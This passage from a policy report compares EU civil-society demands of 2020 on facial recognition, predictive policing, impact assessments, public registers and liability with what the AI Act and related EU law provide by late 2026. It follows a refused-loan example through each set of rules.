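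Another reply was that data protection law already restricts the practice. The GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, and a parallel law for the police allows it only where strictly necessary. BEUC thought that enforcing the GDPR effectively might keep facial recognition within justified limits. The Marseille case supports this view, since a court there also ruled against the trial under existing law. But BEUC added that the GDPR doesn't settle whether society should accept facial recognition in public places at all.

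The consultation produced no majority for a permanent ban. According to the Commission's final report, respondents divided as follows:

| Answer on biometric identification in public spaces | Share |
|---|---|
| Never allow it | 28% |
| No use until specific EU guidelines or legislation exist | 29.2% |
| Allow it only in certain cases or under conditions | 15% |
| No further rules needed | 6.2% |
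| Other requirements, no opinion or no answer | 21.6% |

The first two groups together make up 57.2% of respondents, so a majority opposed using the technology at least until the EU had rules for it. This is roughly the moratorium the Commission had dropped, but without a fixed term. EDRi's guide for individuals may have raised support for a ban.

### From the open letter to Article 5

In January 2021, EDRi and 61 other organisations sent the Commission an open letter asking for red lines in its forthcoming bill. Their examples included biometric mass surveillance, AI in migration control, social scoring and predictive policing. ARTICLE 19's *Open letter* to the Commission later cited a supporting letter from 116 members of the European Parliament. Statewatch's *To protect fundamental rights a ban on biometric mass surveillance is needed* reported that by April more than 43,500 people had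 signed a European citizens' initiative for a ban. The initiative fell far short of the million signatures needed to oblige the Commission to respond formally.

The Commission's bill of April 2021 contained bans, including one on live facial recognition by the police, with exceptions. The European Parliament wanted broader bans. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament votes in favor of banning the use of facial recognition* describes a resolution in which the Parliament also opposed predictive policing and police use of private facial recognition databases. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to remove the exceptions for live identification, but the member states' governments insisted on them in the final negotiations.

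The result is Article 5 of the AI Act. The table compares it with the groups' demands of 2020.

| Demand in 2020 | What Article 5 prohibits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| No biometric surveillance in public spaces | Live remote identification by the police, with three exceptions; building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Searches of recorded footage; live identification by shops and other private users |
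| No predictive policing | Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Forecasts about places; assessments that support a human judgement based on facts linked to a crime |
| No emotion recognition in essential services (EDRi, Access Now), or none until shown harmless (BEUC) | Emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Shops, borders, policing and most public services |
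| No recognition of sensitive traits in essential services | Inferring race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | Disability and gender |
| No general scoring of citizens | Scoring, by public or private bodies, that leads to disproportionate treatment or to worse treatment in an unrelated context | Scoring for a specific, legitimate purpose |
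| No AI at borders | No specific ban | Many border uses are high-risk, including lie detectors |
| No sole reliance on AI for access to public services | No specific ban | Decisions on benefits are high-risk, and the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions |
| No lethal autonomous weapons | No specific ban | Military uses are outside the Act |
| No systems based on flawed science (Access Now) | No general ban | Only particular uses, such as inferring sexual orientation from faces |
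| Limits on monitoring schoolchildren (BEUC) | Emotion recognition in schools | Facial recognition at the school gate |
| A non-biometric alternative for consumers (BEUC) | Nothing | The Act gives no such right |

The three exceptions for live identification are close to the uses that opponents of a ban had defended. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law allowing such use. The police then need an impact assessment and approval from a judge or an independent authority, but in urgent cases they can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. Jakubowska and Naranjo had proposed similar safeguards for targeted uses, but not for scanning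 crowds.

The ban is also limited to live identification, so it doesn't apply if police run recorded footage through the same software the next day. Hungary tested this limit in 2025, when it restricted Pride marches and extended police facial recognition to minor offences, which could include attending a banned march. EDRi and other groups argued that the system worked fast enough to count as live and therefore broke the AI Act. A minor offence would not qualify for any of the ban's three exceptions.

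In February 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on the bans. They confirm that the ban on predictive policing generally doesn't cover crime forecasts about places, so software that sends more patrols to a poor district can remain legal. The ban on emotion recognition is also narrow. Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to detect anger in its employees, but it may use it on customers. BEUC had worried about this sort of commercial use. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them.

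Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies that break the bans up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments kept the original bans and added two, neither of which was on the 2020 lists. They had a larger effect on the uses that the groups wanted banned but lawmakers classed as high-risk. A lie detector at a border, for example, is not banned, and the Act's high-risk safeguards don't apply to it until December 2027. If a public authority already has one by then, those safeguards may not apply to it until August 2030.

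## Impact assessments, public registers and redress

### How an impact assessment would work

Most AI systems would have escaped the proposed bans. Access Now wanted the companies and public bodies behind these systems to carry out a human rights impact assessment, a documented study of how a system affects people's rights. They would have to show that the system did not violate human rights. The process would work roughly like this:

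1. The developer or user examines the risks. A public body also judges whether any interference with rights is necessary and proportionate.
2. It records the risks and adopts safeguards to match them.
3. It publishes the results. Anything that must stay secret goes in a separate annex, which regulators can read.
4. People affected by the system can contest the results, including a finding that it poses no risk.
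5. The developer or user repeats the assessment throughout the system's life.

Requiring impact assessments for every AI system would close the GDPR loophole that worried Access Now, but organisations would still write their own assessments. Access Now relied on publication and outside challenges to check these assessments, and didn't name an authority that would have to approve them.

The burden of proof is also less demanding than it sounds, because companies can test only for harms that someone has thought of. In practice, a bank would have to check for known harms, such as a credit score that rejects women more often than men with similar finances, and publish what it found.

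Chander wanted assessments to cover harm to groups and institutions as well as individuals. Police software can send more patrols to a poor district without making a decision about any particular resident, so an assessment of individual decisions could miss the harm. In its questionnaire answers, EDRi asked for reviews at the design, development, testing and deployment stages. It also wanted enforceable consequences for systems that fell short, including the power to halt them.

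The AI Now Institute, a research institute at New York University, wanted impact assessments to replace the Commission's conformity assessments, which check a product against a list of requirements. Police software might meet every requirement on data and record-keeping and still do more harm than good. Kak, Richardson and Dobbe (2020), in *Submission to the European Commission on "White Paper on AI"*, therefore argued that nobody should start an assessment already committed to using the system. If the developer couldn't reduce the risks enough, or the affected community still had concerns, it had to be possible to abandon the system.

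In 2018, AI Now published a model of impact assessment for public agencies, which Renda and colleagues summarise. An agency lets the public raise concerns before it signs a contract, then publishes its own assessment and a plan for giving outside researchers access. After a comment period, people can challenge the decision before an oversight body or a court, which can overrule the agency. Access Now's version doesn't clearly give anyone that power.

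Kak and colleagues also proposed paying community members who serve on decision-making bodies and putting printed information in libraries. They took these ideas from a coalition that had studied the failings of a New York City task force on automated decisions. Without such help, public consultation tends to favour people with spare time and technical knowledge.

At least 42 of the 408 position papers stressed fundamental rights, but Renda and colleagues found only six that made impact assessments a main point, at least five of them from NGOs. Liberties, a network of civil liberties organisations, also wanted assessments for all AI applications.

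### Who checks the company's work

In BEUC's *Response to the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the impact assessment determines how risky a product is, and therefore which duties apply. BEUC wanted public authorities to set the method and criteria, so that a company couldn't choose a method that understated its own product's risks.

At least for high-risk products, an independent third party would then check compliance before sale and could demand design changes. The authorities themselves would have to scrutinise the riskiest products. Checks would continue after sale, because updates and further learning can change how a product behaves.

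EDRi also wanted outside bodies to check compliance wherever possible. So did the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, although it supported the Commission's narrow two-part high-risk test, which EDRi and BEUC rejected. CSER's *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* calls for an independent testing centre to assess high-risk systems before sale, on the grounds that self-assessment can't ensure that AI is trustworthy.

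The Commission's final report on the consultation gives these figures for how to enforce the rules:

| Method | Support |
|---|---|
| A combination of checks before and after sale | 62% |
| External assessment of high-risk applications before sale | 28% |
| Self-assessment before sale | 21% |
| Checks only after sale | 3% |

The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could tick several answers. The 62% also supports BEUC's position less than it appears to, because a respondent could favour checks before sale and still want the company to do them.

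Businesses had practical reasons to prefer self-assessment. Besides the bottleneck that the US Chamber of Commerce feared, Renda and colleagues report the objection that industries such as carmaking already face strict checks before sale. Some respondents wanted to test a system's results after launch instead of proving to a regulator beforehand that its training data was good enough. This would be quicker, but the system could harm people before testing revealed the problem.

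Small firms would find any of these procedures harder than large ones would. Access Now and AlgorithmWatch proposed public help with the work.

### Public registers

People can't contest an automated decision if they don't know a computer was involved. Access Now and AlgorithmWatch therefore jointly proposed an EU law requiring every member state to set up a public register of AI and automated decision-making systems. They thought other safeguards were "doomed to fail" without one.

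AlgorithmWatch's *Submission on the European Commission's "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020) describes what a public register would contain. Whoever is responsible for a public-sector system would have to disclose its purpose, its developer and the logic of its model. Each entry would be easy to read and available in a standard machine-readable format. Public authorities would also publish the results of their impact assessments in the register.

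Private companies would have to disclose the same facts if their system significantly affected an individual, a group or society. Access Now left open whether the register should also include details of private companies' impact assessments. Both groups also wanted public authorities to notify people without delay if an AI system had made or significantly influenced a decision about them. A register alone wouldn't keep people informed, since few would think to search it after receiving a letter from the welfare office.

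The Dutch government's welfare fraud detection system, SyRI, shows why disclosure matters. After campaigners sued, a court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020, partly because the government had revealed too little about how it worked for anyone to check it. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched registers in September 2020, so the proposal was at least workable for a city. But a register contains only the systems that organisations disclose, and neither group proposed a specific penalty for leaving one out.

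### Expert centres, researchers and trade secrets

The two groups also wanted each country to have an independent centre of expertise on AI. It would do research, advise regulators, government and industry, and help small firms with impact assessments and registration.

The centres would have no regulatory powers. Access Now argued that these cases are mainly about how an institution treats people, whatever technology it uses, and that data protection authorities and equality bodies are best placed to judge that. It also acknowledged that those bodies were already short of money and expertise. A centre could supply some of the expertise, but it couldn't take over a case that a regulator had no time to pursue.

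Renda and colleagues report that at least 24 of the position papers supported an EU agency for AI and 15 a looser committee or board, while at least 14 opposed any new institution.

Unlike Access Now, AlgorithmWatch also demanded that independent researchers, journalists and civil society organisations have a legal right to access training data and results for public-interest research. Access would be tiered, as it is for some health data, with the most sensitive material available only in secure computing environments. Online platforms would also have to provide usable data on advertising, content moderation and recommendations. Outsiders could then test an operator's description of its system.

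Companies replied that disclosure could expose trade secrets and make systems easier to attack. Access Now's confidential annex deals with part of this objection, because a regulator can read a secret without a competitor seeing it. Kak and colleagues thought that many audits would need only a system's inputs and outputs and basic information about the algorithm, not its source code. They also complained that sellers often claim every aspect of a system is secret, and wanted public contracts to include a waiver of such claims.

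### A refused loan under the 2020 proposals

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a €10,000 loan. A credit agency's software gave her a low score, partly because of her postcode and shopping habits, and a bank employee signed the refusal without looking into it.

Under the joint proposal, the bank's use of the score would be in the public register, since a refused loan is probably a significant effect. The applicant could read there about the score's purpose and logic. Under AlgorithmWatch's proposals, she could also obtain all relevant information about her case, inspect the system and its documentation, and get an affordable, impartial review.

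AlgorithmWatch recognised that an explanation helps a customer refused by a bank only if she has legal grounds for a challenge, such as discrimination law. She may struggle to find such grounds if the software marked her down for her postcode. EDRi pointed out that the law didn't prohibit AI from discriminating on grounds such as financial status, so she might learn the exact reason for the refusal and still have no case.

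BEUC wanted people to be able to object to an algorithmic decision itself and speak to someone able to explain and correct it. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions that rely solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects, so it might not cover a decision that an employee has signed. BEUC's right to object would have none of these limits. However, Kak and colleagues point to research showing that people are often bad at telling good algorithmic predictions from bad ones, so a second employee reviewing the decision may also simply accept the algorithm's score.

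If the bank still refused, Chander would let her complain to a data protection authority, an ombudsman or an equality body, alone or as part of a group. A group complaint could matter more, because hundreds of refusals from the same postcode might reveal a pattern that a single refusal would not. BEUC also wanted consumer organisations to be able to bring collective actions in court.

BEUC's other two demands would help her less than they appear to, because they concern defective products and a refused loan doesn't fit easily into that category. One would reverse the burden of proof, so that the party with access to the relevant information would have to investigate what went wrong. The other would make everyone who supplied a digital product jointly liable, so that the developer and the manufacturer couldn't each blame the other. BEUC's general principle that companies should be able to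 show that they comply with the law, including the rules on discrimination, is more useful to her.

EDRi wanted to hold producers liable if they kept their source code secret and failed to fix problems that others reported, or prevented others from fixing them. Software licences often exclude liability altogether, and EDRi also wanted the law to limit this.

Liability reform was more popular than most of the groups' demands. Wahl reports that 60.7% of respondents wanted to revise the Product Liability Directive, the EU's 1985 law on defective products, to cover certain AI applications. In a separate question, 47% supported adapting national liability rules for all AI applications. At least eight position papers described the existing rules as probably sufficient, and at least six opposed strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove fault, because it could discourage investment.

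### What the AI Act provides

The AI Act has a version of most of these ideas, but nearly all of them apply only to high-risk systems.

| Provision | What it does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27, impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess effects on rights before first use and notify the authority that enforces the Act | Most other private users, including ordinary employers; a duty to consult those affected; a procedure for contesting the result |
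| Articles 49 and 71, registration | Providers enter most Annex III systems in an EU database; public authorities register their use and summarise their impact assessment | Private users; public access to entries on policing, migration and border control |
| Article 85, complaints | Anyone can report a suspected breach to the enforcing authority | A right to a decision on one's own case |
| Article 86, explanation | People can ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them and relies on an Annex III system | A right to have the decision changed |
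| Article 110, collective actions | Consumer organisations can sue companies over breaches that harm consumers | Disputes between citizens and public authorities, such as those over welfare |

The Act also lets most providers of Annex III systems check their own compliance. Third-party checks apply mainly to certain biometric systems, so BEUC did not get them for most of the list. National rights bodies can obtain documentation about high-risk systems, which is close to EDRi's preference for using existing institutions. The Act gives researchers no general right to data, although the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms and search engines.

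The 2026 amendments postponed the impact assessments to December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is presumably postponed too. Complaints and collective actions are possible now, but until December 2027 they are useful mostly against breaches of rules that already apply, such as the bans.

The European Commission had also proposed to end providers' duty to register Annex III systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. The Parliament and the Council kept the duty. Without it, outsiders would have had no easy way to find these systems.

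EDRi, Access Now and other groups complained in April 2024 that Article 27 doesn't clearly oblige anyone to prevent the harms that an assessment identifies. The text supports them, since it requires a description of the risks and of the measures to take if those risks materialise. After the political deal of December 2023, BEUC welcomed the complaints procedure and collective actions but thought the law relied too heavily on companies to regulate themselves.

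Even willing organisations may struggle to carry out the assessment. *Assessing high risk AI* (2025), a study by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), reported that many developers and users lacked a systematic way to assess risks to rights. In *The AI Act*, Mantelero (2025) described the implementation of Article 27 as still under way and called for a more coherent framework.

### The same loan in December 2026

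Someone refused credit has better protection than in 2020, but little of it comes from the AI Act. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 of the GDPR may therefore apply even if an employee signed the refusal letter, and the applicant may be able to demand human intervention and contest the result.

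In February 2025 the same court ruled that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. A company that invokes trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. This is much the same solution as Access Now's confidential annex.

New EU rules on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, go further. If a lender uses automated processing to assess an applicant's creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for an explanation, give their own view and have a person review the decision. This applies even if the decision isn't solely automated. For consumer credit, that is close to what BEUC had asked for.

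From December 2027, the bank will also have to tell her that it uses a high-risk system, and it will have to assess the system's effects on rights. She won't be able to read that assessment in the EU database, because the bank isn't a public authority, but the credit agency's entry should at least describe what the score is for and how it works.

Compensation is harder to get. Member states must write the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product and can make several suppliers jointly liable, as BEUC wanted. The consumer still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult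 and the consumer shows that the defect or link is likely.

None of this helps the loan applicant, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, once they had proved fault, to establish that it had caused the harm. BEUC thought victims could not realistically prove fault when systems were opaque. It complained that consumers would be better protected if a lawnmower shredded their shoes than if a credit score discriminated against them.

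The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The applicant can still seek compensation for a breach of the GDPR, or sue under discrimination law or national liability rules. If she suspects racial or sex discrimination, EU law already shifts the burden of proof to the bank once she shows facts that suggest discrimination. If only her postcode counted against her, she would first have to show that it was a proxy for a protected characteristic.
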